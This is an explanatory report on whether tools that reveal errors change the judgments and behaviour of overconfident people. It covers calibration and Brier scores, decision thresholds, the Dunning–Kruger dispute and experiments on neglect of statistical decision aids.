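# Do tools that reveal errors change the behaviour of overconfident people?

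## Overconfidence, and what must happen before a revealed error changes behaviour

Overconfidence means being surer of one's answers, ability or rank than one's record justifies. Writers on judgment have blamed it for wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles, and many people have tried to correct it by showing the overconfident their mistakes. They have used simple tools such as marked exams and forecasters' score sheets and, more recently, software warnings, statistical aids, training courses and explanations from AI systems.

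Tools that reveal errors are meant to make people more careful next time. This effect is hard to establish, because a person can sincerely report feeling less sure and then trade, drive or diagnose exactly as before. Changes in reported confidence and in behaviour therefore need separate evidence.

### Three forms of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three kinds of error that earlier writers had often treated as one. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did. For example, a student believes she got five quiz questions out of ten right when she got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high, as when a student thinks his score was the best in the class but half the class beat him. Overprecision is being too certain that one knows the truth. A commuter who is certain that the drive takes 40 to 45 minutes, when it takes anything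 from 30 to 70, is overprecise even if the middle of the range is about right. Researchers usually test for it by asking for a range that the person is 90% sure contains some figure, such as the length of the Nile. Those ranges contain the right figure less than half the time.

Moore and Healy found that about 64% of empirical studies of overconfidence examined overestimation, 31% overprecision and only 5% overplacement. A separate literature on the "better-than-average" effect includes more work on overplacement.

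One form of overconfidence can increase while another decreases. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but believe they did better. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, participants thought they had, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the indigenous vegetation of the Amazon. Showing such people their true rank would probably make them more confident.

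Moore and Healy explain overestimation without assuming vanity. Suppose a student expects to get five out of ten on a quiz, but it turns out to be hard and the true score is two. The student has a gut feeling of having done badly, but gut feelings are unreliable, so by Bayes' rule a sensible estimate lies somewhere between two and five, which is an overestimate. The student knows even less about everyone else, so guesses that their scores were closer to five and concludes that the others did better. Researchers dispute why low performers overestimate themselves most (the Dunning–Kruger effect), and similar reasoning bears on that dispute. If much overestimation arises this way, the student lacks only information, and a reliable score report should correct the estimate. Overprecision looks harder to correct, because Moore and Healy found it more persistent than the other two forms of overconfidence.

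### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Most of the evidence comes from studies in which researchers ask people a two-choice question, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then ask how likely it is, from 50% to 100%, that their answer is right. About 74% of the overestimation studies in Moore and Healy's count used this format. It cannot separate overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of a single answer is both. But it gives a confidence rating for every answer, which researchers can compare with whether the answer was right.

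Two measures compare people's confidence with their accuracy. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A well-calibrated person is right on 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence. Discrimination is the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call a general tendency towards high or low confidence "bias" and the ability to tell good answers from bad ones "sensitivity", and they warn that researchers often conflate the two. Someone may be highly confident throughout without knowing which answers are weak, or may rate every answer low out of shyness despite being able to pick out the good ones.

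In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a language model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. The estimates averaged 62%, but the model solved only nine of the conjectures, or 10%, so it was very poorly calibrated. Its estimates still helped distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't. In a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, the solved one had the higher estimate about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

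The Brier score puts calibration and discrimination into a single number. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it to grade rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. In the form now common, one takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if not), squares it, and averages over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and answering "50%" every time earns 0.25. (Brier's original version ran from 0 to 2, because he added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately.)

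In this made-up example, a person answers five questions and is scored twice, first on their stated confidence and then with their confidence in each answer lowered by 20 points.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Squared gap | Confidence less 20 points | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Right | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Wrong | 80% | 0.64 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Right | 70% | 0.09 | 50% | 0.25 |
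| Wrong | 70% | 0.49 | 50% | 0.25 |
| **Average: 60% right** | **80%** | **0.248** | **60%** | **0.208** |

At first the person is 20 points overconfident and scores barely better than someone who says "50%" to everything. After the cut, average confidence equals the share of right answers and the score improves to 0.208. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* computes discrimination as average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. This stays the same, at 83.3 − 75 = 8.3 points before the cut and 63.3 − 55 = 8.3 points after it. The person has become less confident across the board without learning which answers to distrust. Someone who said "60%" all five times would match the overall success rate just as well, with no discrimination, and would score 0.24.

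*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports something close to this uniform cut in a real experiment. In it, 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells were cancerous. They practised while seeing the predictions of an image classifier that was right 94% of the time, and then took a test without it. One group saw the classifier's original probabilities, which were more cautious than its accuracy warranted; a second saw probabilities adjusted to match that accuracy; a third saw only its verdicts. Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error, on a scale where zero is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, largely because people made fewer extreme judgments. It had no clear advantage over the other groups in discrimination, and accuracy rose by about three percentage points in all three. The improvement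 in calibration lasted without the tool at least until the end of the session, which many studies don't check. However, participants only typed in probabilities, for a possible $4 bonus, and did not have to decide whether to treat a patient.

### The steps between an error and a change of conduct

*Consequences of individual feedback on behavior in organizations* (1979), a review of feedback at work, distinguished how people perceive feedback, whether they accept it, and whether they are willing to respond to it. For overconfidence, it helps to separate five steps. The person has to look at the correction, accept it as a fair account of their own performance, become less sure as a result, remember the correction until the next decision, and then act differently.

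| Step | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|
| Looks at it | Whether the person opens the report, how long they spend on it, what they would pay to see it or avoid it |
| Accepts it | Ratings of how accurate or fair the feedback is; whether the person revises the answer |
| Becomes less sure | Stated probabilities, guesses at one's own score or rank, width of ranges; from these, calibration and the Brier score |
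| Remembers it | Recall of the feedback after a delay; confidence on a later test without the tool |
| Acts differently | Bets, trades, driving speed, second opinions sought, risks declined |

The losses at each step compound. If, for illustration, four in five people got through each step, about half (0.8³ = 51%) would report lower confidence, and about a third (0.8⁵ = 33%) would change their behaviour. A researcher who measured only stated confidence would overstate the practical effect by about half, even with accurate measurements.

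People can also skip steps and change their behaviour without changing their beliefs. A driver may slow down because the car keeps beeping, yet still believe the original speed was safe. The change may last only as long as the beeping.

Most studies measure only stated confidence, not behaviour, mainly for practical reasons. Estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more trials, according to *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, and a participant can give a hundred probabilities in an afternoon. People make consequential decisions far less often, and the results depend partly on luck. Judging someone's conduct also requires knowing what they stood to gain and lose.

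### When lower confidence changes an act

In this report, an act is reckless if the person's true chance of being right does not justify its risk. This differs from the everyday sense, since someone can act recklessly while sincerely believing that the act is safe.

Suppose acting gains 1 if a person is right and loses 4 if they are wrong, while holding back gains and loses nothing. If p is the chance of being right, the average result of acting is p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 80%. Doctors have used the same reasoning since the 1970s to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that doctors should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). Here B is the net benefit of treating someone who is ill, and H is the net harm of treating someone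 who is not. With B = 1 and H = 4, the threshold is 1/1.25, or 80%.

Suppose an overconfident person in this position is right 65% of the time but feels 95% sure. They expect each act to be worth 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 on average, but it is actually worth 0.65 − 1.40 = −0.75. A tool then shows them their record, and their confidence drops to 85%. Acting still looks worthwhile (0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25), so they carry on and keep losing an average of 0.75 each time. If their confidence had dropped to 75%, they would have expected to lose by acting (0.75 − 1.00 = −0.25) and would have stopped, even though they were still ten points overconfident.

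The Brier score ranks these two changes in the wrong order for anyone who cares about the losses. When the true chance is p and the stated chance is q, the expected score exceeds the best attainable one by (q − p)². Going from 95% to 85% therefore improves this person's expected score by 0.05 but doesn't reduce their losses. Going from 85% to 75% improves it by only a further 0.03 but reduces their losses by 0.75 per act. A calibration study could correctly report the first change as a success even though the person's behaviour hadn't changed.

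Medical textbooks make the same point about tests. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a primer on probability for clinicians, gives the example of a man with typical chest pain on exertion, who has a 90% chance of coronary artery disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most physicians would start treatment at a probability well below 76%, so neither result would change their decision to treat.

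In real decisions, people can often check before acting. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two thresholds, one between doing nothing and testing and another between testing and treating without a test. The option to check weakens the conclusion about the drop to 85%. Suppose a check would take 0.4 off the person's result but let them find out for certain whether they were right, and they would then act only if they were. At 95% confidence the check does not seem worthwhile, because the expected loss it would prevent is only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. At 85% that loss is 0.6, so the check seems worthwhile. The person's true average result would then rise from −0.75 to 0.65 − 0.40 = +0.25. Modest corrections may do most of their good where an easy check is available, and a study that recorded only whether people finally acted could miss that.

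Lower confidence is not good in itself, either. Someone who correctly believes they are right 85% of the time gains 0.25 per act. A blanket warning that lowered their confidence to 75% would stop them acting and lose them that gain. Discrimination matters as well. Suppose the person with the 65% record is right 90% of the time in half the cases and 40% of the time in the other half. Better calibration alone would lead them to stop acting and break even. If they could also tell the two kinds of case apart, they would act only on the strong ones and gain 0.5 each time.

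Outside worked examples, researchers aren't given the payoffs. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that the classic formula has had limited use in clinics partly because its thresholds look implausibly far from those at which doctors act. One reason they suggest is that people weigh benefits and harms differently. So someone who carries on after seeing a correction may have fully believed it but still been above their own threshold.

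### Two expectations

One long-standing view is that honest scoring, given often enough, corrects overconfidence. Brier thought that a little experience with his score would convince a forecaster who claimed unearned certainty that he was "fooling nobody but himself". Some evidence from the professions supports this view. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, notes that expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US National Weather Service forecasters show little or no overconfidence, and that all of them get regular feedback on their judgments. That comparison alone cannot show how much of their lack of overconfidence is due to feedback and how much to overconfident people leaving such jobs.

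The rival view is that people rationalise corrections away, finding reasons to dismiss them because they are unwelcome rather than because they are weak evidence. Brier's article hints at this. Some forecasters at first criticised his scoring method, which he put down to misunderstanding or to "disillusionment" at finding how rarely they could predict rain with much certainty, though they may also have had better reasons that he does not record. Research on feedback in general leaves room for both views. Kluger and DeNisi's meta-analysis, *Feedback Interventions*, pooled many studies and found that telling people about their performance improves it on average, but the effects vary widely. On calibration in particular, *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* interprets earlier research as showing that neither telling people after each judgment whether they were right nor paying them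 by a score like Brier's makes them better calibrated.

The hopeful and sceptical views differ about a person who feels 95% sure but is right 65% of the time. On the hopeful view, seeing those two figures side by side often enough will bring the person's confidence below 80%, and they will stop acting. On the sceptical view, they will decide that the questions were unfair or the sample unlucky, remain 95% sure, and keep acting.

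## The Dunning–Kruger effect and the dispute over what it shows

People may also fail to benefit from a correction because they cannot see that it is right. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that people who lack a skill are overconfident because they carry a "dual burden". They make more mistakes and also lack the knowledge to notice them. A student who does not know the rules of grammar, for example, writes faulty sentences and has trouble spotting the faults. Most researchers accept that low scorers overrate themselves on average, but they disagree about why, and which tools are likely to help depends on which explanation is right.

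### The 1999 studies

Kruger and Dunning tested Cornell undergraduates on humour, logic, grammar and puzzles about cards. After each test, the students guessed the percentile rank of their score, where 50 is average. In the first test, on humour, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers scored them by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The bottom quarter ranked at the 12th percentile on average, but put themselves at the 58th.

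| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual rank | Bottom quarter: guess | Top quarter: actual rank | Top quarter: guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

On all three tests, the low scorers ranked themselves lower than the top scorers ranked themselves, so these rankings don't support the popular idea that the least able people are the most confident. Still, people's guesses about their scores were a poor guide to their skill. On the 20 logic questions, the bottom quarter thought they had 14.2 right and the top quarter thought they had 14.0, but their actual scores were 9.6 and 16.9.

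Kruger and Dunning expected the effect only where knowing how to do something is much the same as knowing how to judge it, as in grammar. They did not expect it in golf, because a bad golfer can see where the ball lands. Nor did they expect it in translating Slovenian proverbs, because most people have no idea where to begin and so know that they cannot do it.

### Seeing better work and learning the skill

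Two of the experiments resemble tools for correcting overconfidence. Four to six weeks after the grammar test, the researchers invited back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top. Each student marked five classmates' papers, whose scores had the same average and spread as the whole group's, then looked at their own paper again and re-rated themselves.

The bottom quarter marked the papers less accurately than the top quarter, with average correlations of 0.37 and 0.66 between their marks and the true scores. They had just seen papers that averaged about four more correct answers than their own, yet they did not lower their self-ratings. The top scorers raised their self-ratings, which made those ratings more accurate. This is discouraging for any tool that shows people good examples and leaves them to judge how their own work compares. But the researchers gave nobody an answer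 key or a score, so they did not test the effect of having one's own work marked.

The other experiment used the card puzzles. A typical puzzle shows four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and a rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The student has to choose the cards that could expose a violation, in this case A and 4. After ten such puzzles, a random half of the 140 students worked through a short packet on how to test such rules, while the rest spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Everyone then reviewed their own answers and rated themselves again. Students in the bottom quarter had solved an average of only 0.3 puzzles.

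| Bottom quarter's guesses | Trained: before | Trained: after | Untrained: before | Untrained: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved, out of ten | 5.3 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Rank on the test | 51 | 32 | 55 | no significant change |
| Rank in logical ability | 55 | 44 | 55 | no significant change |

Kruger and Dunning concluded that one way to make people recognise their incompetence is to make them competent. The lesson was assigned at random, so it did cause the drop in confidence. It is less clear whether confidence fell because the students had become better at judging answers or only because they had found out that their own were wrong. They had got nearly everything wrong, perhaps by repeating one mistake, so learning the correct method in effect also told them which answers were wrong. A third group that got its marks but no lesson would have separated the two explanations,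 but the experiment had no such group.

The measure of insight has a similar problem. The researchers counted how many of each student's ten answers the student correctly judged to be right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, trained students scored 9.3 and untrained students 3.5. But a student who got all ten wrong and believed that 6.3 were right would have judged 3.7 correctly. For students this close to zero, the insight score is almost the same as ten minus the overestimate. Kruger and Dunning's finding that one statistically accounts for the other therefore adds little.

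### How equal ignorance produces the same graph

The best-known objection is regression to the mean. When researchers select people for an extreme result on one measure, those people's average on any imperfectly related measure will usually be less extreme. Yarkoni (2010), in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn't*, gives the example of antidepressant trials, in which patients tend to improve on the placebo as well as on the drug. If people enter a trial when they feel unusually bad, some would have improved anyway. Sorting students into quarters by test score has the same effect, because researchers use the same score to place students in the bottom quarter and to judge their self-estimates. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* criticises this as "double dipping" into the data.

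Kruger and Dunning anticipated the objection and replied that regression alone would make the top quarter of performers misjudge themselves as much as the bottom quarter, whereas the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large. Krueger and Mueller (Joachim Krueger is a different person from Justin Kruger) answered in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) by adding a second factor, the general tendency to rate oneself above average.

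Suppose that nobody has any idea how well they did, and that everyone guesses the 65th percentile.

| Quarter | Average actual rank | Guess | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 12.5 | 65 | +52.5 |
| Second | 37.5 | 65 | +27.5 |
| Third | 62.5 | 65 | +2.5 |
| Top | 87.5 | 65 | −22.5 |

If everyone guesses that they rank at the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter overrate themselves by an average of 52.5 points and the top quarter underrate themselves by 22.5, although all of them know equally little about their own rank. If everyone had guessed 50, both errors would have been 37.5 points, so the difference between them comes entirely from the shared optimism. Giving everyone the same small amount of self-knowledge brings the numbers closer to the real ones. If each guess starts at 65 and moves up or down by 0.2 points for every point the person's true rank is above or below 50, the bottom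 quarter guess 57.5 on average and the top quarter 72.5. Their errors are then +45 and −15, a ratio of three to one.

Krueger and Mueller also ran a replication and found no sign that differences in insight explained the errors. When they statistically removed either regression or the better-than-average tendency, the errors were no longer lopsided.

The calculation shows that the quartile graph alone is not evidence that low scorers have less insight than high scorers. It doesn't show that low scorers judge themselves well. In the example, a person at the 12th percentile believes they are at the 65th, and will take on work they cannot do. The exception is a low scorer who merely had a bad day, whose higher self-estimate may be more accurate than the test. The calculation also doesn't account for the result of the card-puzzle experiment, because regression would have affected the trained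 and untrained students alike.

### Task difficulty, random numbers and finer tests

Burson, Larrick and Klayman argued in *Skilled or Unskilled, but Still Unaware of It* (2006) that the pattern depends on how hard the task feels. According to *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008), people in their studies took easy or hard versions of tasks such as trivia quizzes. After an easy version, people of all skill levels thought they had beaten most others, so the low scorers looked badly overconfident. After a hard version, everyone thought they had done badly, so the low scorers looked accurate and the top scorers greatly underrated themselves. In the example above, if everyone guesses the 35th percentile, the bottom quarter are wrong by 22.5 points on average and the top quarter by 52.5. This agrees with Moore and Healy's finding that people rank themselves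 too low on hard tasks.

Difficulty also depends on the person's ability. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) found more overconfidence among less able participants and treated this as a consequence of the general rule that people are more overconfident on hard tasks.

*Random Number Simulations Reveal How Random Noise Affects the Measurements* (Nuhfer, Cogan and colleagues, 2016) compared simulated data with the self-assessments and science-literacy scores of 1,154 people. Random numbers can produce much of the familiar graph, because random guesses average about 50 in every quarter of the test-takers. But real self-assessments are not random. A later paper, *How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations* (Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues), found that they generally reflected competence. It also found that experts judged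 themselves more accurately than novices did, which is part of what Kruger and Dunning had proposed. One critic of the effect, writing in Scientific American about their own team's work, reports that nearly 80% of unskilled students estimated their ability fairly well and 3.9% significantly underestimated it. That leaves roughly one in six who overestimated it, though these shares depend on how large an error still counts as a fairly good estimate.

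Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tested for the effect without sorting people into quarters. If low scorers have less insight, their self-estimates should be more scattered, and the line relating self-estimates to scores should be curved. The researchers looked for both patterns in a sample from the general public and found much less evidence for the effect than the 1999 studies had suggested.

### The defenders' replies

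Ehrlinger and colleagues, who included Kruger and Dunning, examined the dispute using a real exam. They asked 124 psychology students to estimate their results as they handed in their papers. The bottom quarter ranked at the 15th percentile but guessed the 61st. They thought they had scored about 30 out of 40, but had scored 22. The researchers used a second exam five weeks later to measure how much of a student's rank was luck. Ranks on the two exams had a correlation of 0.52. The standard correction for an unreliable test divides the slope of the line relating guesses to scores by this correlation. It reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate only from 49 percentile points to about 44.

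That is a good answer to anyone who thinks the low scorers were just unlucky on the day, but it doesn't address the version of the objection in which everyone has little idea how they did and guesses high. In the example where everyone guesses 65, the slope is zero. Dividing zero by 0.52 still gives zero, so the correction would leave all 52.5 points in place. Both sides should therefore expect a large overestimate to remain after the correction.

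Ehrlinger and colleagues pointed out that the original tests were hard. The bottom quarter got between 3% and 48% of the answers right, yet ranked themselves above average. However, Burson and colleagues' argument is about how hard a test feels, and students who solved an average of 0.3 puzzles but thought they had solved more than five had not noticed how hard the test was.

The defenders also checked whether low scorers privately knew how badly they had done and were saving face. They offered students up to $100 for an exact estimate of their score on a logic test. Nobody won the $100, and the estimates did not improve. At a shooting competition, they offered gun owners an extra $5 if their confidence matched their performance on a gun-safety quiz, and the low scorers became slightly more overconfident if anything. With only 57 students and 46 gun owners, these studies could have missed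 a small improvement. Still, they make it likely that most low scorers sincerely believe their estimates.

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, tried to settle the matter with far more people. They repeated the grammar and logic tests online and analysed about 3,500 people in each. Their model, like Moore and Healy's, assumes that a test-taker sensibly combines a prior belief about their own ability with the impression of having got each question right or wrong. That impression is sometimes mistaken. If P is the chance of getting a question right and ε is the chance of misjudging one's own answer, then, leaving out lucky guesses, the chance of believing that the answer is right is

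(1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P).

With ε = 0.4, someone who gets 90% of questions right feels right on 58% of them, and someone who gets 20% right feels right on 44%. The 70-point gap in skill becomes a 14-point gap in how often they feel right, so both people sensibly stay close to what they believed beforehand. In one version of the model, ε is the same for everyone, while in the other, which represents Kruger and Dunning's account, it is higher for people with lower scores.

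The second version, which let ε vary, fitted better on both tests by a margin far beyond chance, but it reduced the model's squared error by only about 1% for grammar and 1.6% for logic. By its best estimate, people with the lowest scores on the logic test misjudge half of their answers, the same as if they were guessing, while people with perfect scores misjudge 35%. On the grammar test, the figures were 45% and 35%. So low performers probably have less insight, but the difference is modest, and high performers don't have much either.

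That may also explain why Gignac and Zajenkowski found so little. Jansen and colleagues ran simulations beforehand in which samples of 4,000 favoured the Dunning–Kruger version only 82% to 85% of the time, so a much smaller study could easily miss the difference. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a paper on people who use AI systems, says that how to interpret and measure the effect is still debated.

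### What each account predicts for tools

If low performers cannot recognise good work, pointing out their errors should achieve little until someone teaches them the skill. This prediction is most plausible for tools that leave the judging to the user, such as model answers, other people's work, or a warning with a technical explanation. It is less plausible for a plain score, because a student who is bad at grammar can still understand "9 out of 20" on a grammar test and will accept it if they have some trust in whoever marked it.

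If people misjudge their ability because their self-knowledge is noisy and they tend to guess high, simple, accurate feedback should correct most of the error for skilled and unskilled people alike. Feedback should also include the person's rank if, as Burson and colleagues argue, people misjudge how hard others found the task. An accurate report would then raise the confidence of a top scorer on a hard test.

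Telling people their scores could correct much of their overconfidence, judging by the defenders' own figures. Ehrlinger and colleagues calculated how much weight students on four tests gave to their own estimated score, and to their estimate of the average student's score, when guessing their rank. When the researchers replaced each student's estimated score with the real one, the bottom quarter's average calculated guess fell from the 58th percentile to the 28th. Their true rank was the 13th percentile, so this removed two-thirds of the error. Replacing only the estimated average with the true one raised the guess to the 63rd percentile, because low scorers had overestimated how well other people did. A tool that reported only the class average might therefore make these students more overconfident.

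However, no student in this exercise received a score, and the card-puzzle experiment gives a reason to doubt the size of the effect. For the bottom quarter on that test, the calculation predicts that students who knew their true score would lower their guess from the 53rd percentile to about the 12th. The trained students learned their scores almost exactly, but their guess fell only to the 32nd. The lesson may also have persuaded them that everyone found the puzzles hard.

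Some of the error seems to arise when people turn a score into a rank. On all four tests, people in the bottom quarter guessed, on average, a slightly lower score for themselves than for the average student, yet they placed themselves above the 50th percentile. A report that states their rank would spare them that step.

Even a sensible person should not accept a single report in full. The two psychology exams had a correlation of 0.52, so a student at the 15th percentile on one should expect to rank at about the 32nd on the next (50 − 0.52 × 35). A low scorer who thinks "I'm probably better than that" is therefore partly right. Only repeated reports justify accepting the low rank in full.

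Repeated feedback does not help everyone. Ehrlinger and colleagues cite a study by Hacker and colleagues (2000) that followed students through a semester of exams. The good students became better at predicting their marks, but the poorest did not, despite clear and repeated feedback. This counts against the idea that accurate feedback is enough. It doesn't show whether the weakest students misunderstood their marks or found reasons to discount them. They may also have known roughly where they stood and still hoped to do better next time. Simons found this pattern in *Unskilled and optimistic*, where people knew their relative skill accurately but still made overconfident predictions about how they would do.

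## Whether people look at a correction and heed it

Overconfidence might stop people from looking at a correction or taking it seriously, because a person who already feels sure has little reason to check. Sieck and Arkes (2005) tested this idea in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* by offering people a statistical equation that was better at the task than they were and recording how often they consulted it. The researchers then tried to reduce people's overconfidence to see whether they would consult the equation more.

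### The juror experiments

Participants at Ohio State University played lawyers who had to predict whether prospective jurors would let terminally ill patients end their own lives. The jurors were real people who had answered a 1993 survey. Participants saw five facts about each juror: age, party affiliation, whether they drank alcohol, how often they went to religious services, and what they thought of premarital sex. Participants predicted "yes" or "no" and gave their confidence on the usual 50% to 100% scale.

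The researchers built the equation from the answers of 286 respondents, and it classified 77% of them correctly. It was right for 74% of the 184 other respondents they used as test cases. Always answering "yes" would have been right for 60% of those cases, and using only the person's view of premarital sex would have been right for 70%. Participants could click a button to see the equation's prediction for each juror. In the instructions, the researchers gave participants the 77% figure, warned that the equation might do slightly worse on new people, and left them free to follow or ignore it.

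In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors and, after a break, a test set of 60 more. About half had access to the equation, and about half got outcome feedback on the first 120, learning each juror's real answer after predicting it. On the test set, students without the equation were about 76% confident and 61% to 62% right. Those who could consult it were about as confident and 65% right. Outcome feedback made no detectable difference to accuracy or overconfidence. It also didn't make students look at the equation more. They opened it for 30% of the test jurors with feedback and 43% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

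Afterwards, Sieck and Arkes asked the students about the cases in which their answer had differed from the equation's. The instructions pointed out that one of the two had to be right each time. The students without feedback thought they had been right in 61% of these cases, and those with feedback said 49%. The true figure was about 25% for both groups. Many students could not have known at the time that they were disagreeing with the equation, because they had not opened it. Others had looked at it and overruled it. One participant wrote that when the two differed, "I still went with my gut feeling".

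Sieck and Arkes paid the 148 participants in their second experiment $10 each, in case students who took part for course credit hadn't cared. They doubted that explanation, since copying the equation's answers would have been less work than studying the jurors. This time everyone had the equation and outcome feedback. After the first 120 jurors, some participants also received calibration feedback in bar graphs, which showed their average confidence beside the percentage they got right. A separate graph covered the cases where they and the equation had differed. While looking at each graph, they had to say whether it showed overconfidence. The calibration feedback had no detectable effect on anything, perhaps because there was little overconfidence to correct. Participants who received no calibration feedback in this experiment were only seven or eight points overconfident.

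A different addition did change behaviour. After every 40 jurors in the first set, some participants had to recall the cases where they had differed from the equation and say whether they had been right at least half the time. On the test set, they opened the equation for 39% to 48% of jurors, compared with 26% to 29% for participants who hadn't been asked the question. Their Brier scores and discrimination also improved a little. But they were no less confident or overconfident than the others, either at the end of the first set or on the test.

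Sieck and Arkes could only speculate about the reason. The most likely one seems to be that people had to open the equation often during the first set to answer the question, and got used to opening it. Liking statistics had a correlation of 0.29 with opening the equation among participants who did not get the question, but 0.02 among those who did. So a simple prompt can get people to look at an aid even if they stay just as confident and don't like statistics.

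### Feedback that people had to recall

In the third experiment, 75 students judged 60 jurors without the equation and without learning the answers. About half then saw a graph of their calibration and had to enter from memory their average confidence, their percentage of right answers, and how much and in which direction they should adjust their confidence. They could go back to the graph, but they could not continue until every entry was correct. Everyone then got access to the equation for the test.

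| On the test set | No feedback | Feedback with recall |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors for whom they opened the equation | 48% | 68% |
| Answers that matched the equation's | 78% | 87% |
| Right answers | 64% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Accuracy rose by about as much as one would expect from agreeing with the equation more often. When a person and the equation differed, the person was right about 25% of the time and the equation about 75%, so each disagreement lowered the person's score by half a right answer on average. The equation was right on 74% of jurors, so someone who differs from it on 22% of them should get 74 − 0.5 × 22 = 63% right, and someone who differs on 13% should get 67.5%. Students seem to have improved by disagreeing with the equation less often, not by becoming better judges of jurors.

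Stated confidence was the same in both groups, even though one had received feedback that they were too sure. Sieck and Arkes also gave the feedback to a separate group who never saw the equation. There it lowered average confidence from 74.6% to 71.1% and left accuracy about the same. In the main experiment, the students who got feedback also looked at the equation more. The probabilities that came with it averaged about 75%, which probably raised their confidence again. Their overconfidence fell because their accuracy had risen, so a study that recorded only stated confidence would have missed the effect.

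Sieck and Arkes concluded that overconfidence contributes to the neglect of useful aids. Their evidence is good but weaker than that conclusion suggests. The fall of 3.5 points in the separate group was statistically significant only because they tested for a change in one direction, and those students were still 13 points overconfident afterwards. Such a small fall in confidence seems unlikely to be enough to make people open the equation for another 20% of jurors. The feedback also showed people how accurate they had been, which was about 57% in the separate group. Anyone who learns that and then hears of an equation that gets 77% right has a good reason to use it, however sure they feel about a particular juror.

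The feedback got students to differ from the equation less often, but they still didn't realise how badly they had done when they differed from it. After the test, students who had the feedback overestimated how often they had been right in those cases by 34 points, compared with 36 points for students without it.

### Aids that professionals leave unused

Professionals neglect aids too, and Sieck and Arkes collected some examples. In a study by Ashton, only 2 of 91 auditors consistently used a simple equation for rating bonds. In a survey of US emergency physicians, 96% knew of the Ottawa Ankle Rule, a short checklist for diagnosing ankle fractures, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time.

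Their most extreme case is a formula for estimating the chance that a patient with chest pain has acute heart disease. Corey and Merenstein (1987), in *Applying the Acute Ischemic Heart Disease Predictive Instrument*, tested it in the emergency department of a community hospital in Pittsburgh. After the trial ended and doctors could choose whether to use the formula, they used it for 2 of 71 eligible patients (2.8%), although the calculation took no more than a minute.

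Sieck and Arkes describe this as a drop from mandatory use of a highly accurate aid, but during the original trial staff had enrolled only 58 of 462 eligible patients, and the doctors were free to disregard the result. In the original article, Corey and Merenstein found that the formula's probabilities matched the actual rates of disease well, but they called its ability to tell the sick from the well "only moderate". The formula seemed to reduce wrong diagnoses of heart disease among 16 patients in one unit. Among 22 patients in the coronary care unit, wrong diagnoses were more common with the formula, though this could have been chance. The researchers said they could not claim an overall benefit.

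They also interviewed the six doctors who had used it most. All six said it told them nothing they didn't already know, and none wanted to keep it. Only one minded the time it took. Several had noticed that a patient whose electrocardiogram showed a heart attack could get the same probability as a patient with an old and much less urgent abnormality. After seeing such an obvious error, doctors trusted the formula less in later cases.

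An overconfident doctor would say "It tells me nothing new", but this may also have been nearly true. In an earlier and larger trial the formula had cut unnecessary admissions by 30%, and Corey and Merenstein calculated that this changed the decision for only one patient in 16. A doctor who judges the formula by memorable cases will seldom see it help, so an aid can look useless to each person who tries it even when it is worth having across a whole hospital.

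### Knowledge, money and instruction

If overconfidence causes neglect, people who think they know the subject should use aids least. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen found this pattern among baseball fans in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (1986). As Sieck and Arkes describe the study, participants took a quiz on baseball and then guessed which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years. They saw the players' batting figures and their teams' positions, and the researchers told them that always choosing the player from the highest-placed team would be right about 75% of the time. Participants who had done badly on the quiz relied on this rule more and picked more winners than the knowledgeable ones, who were more confident.

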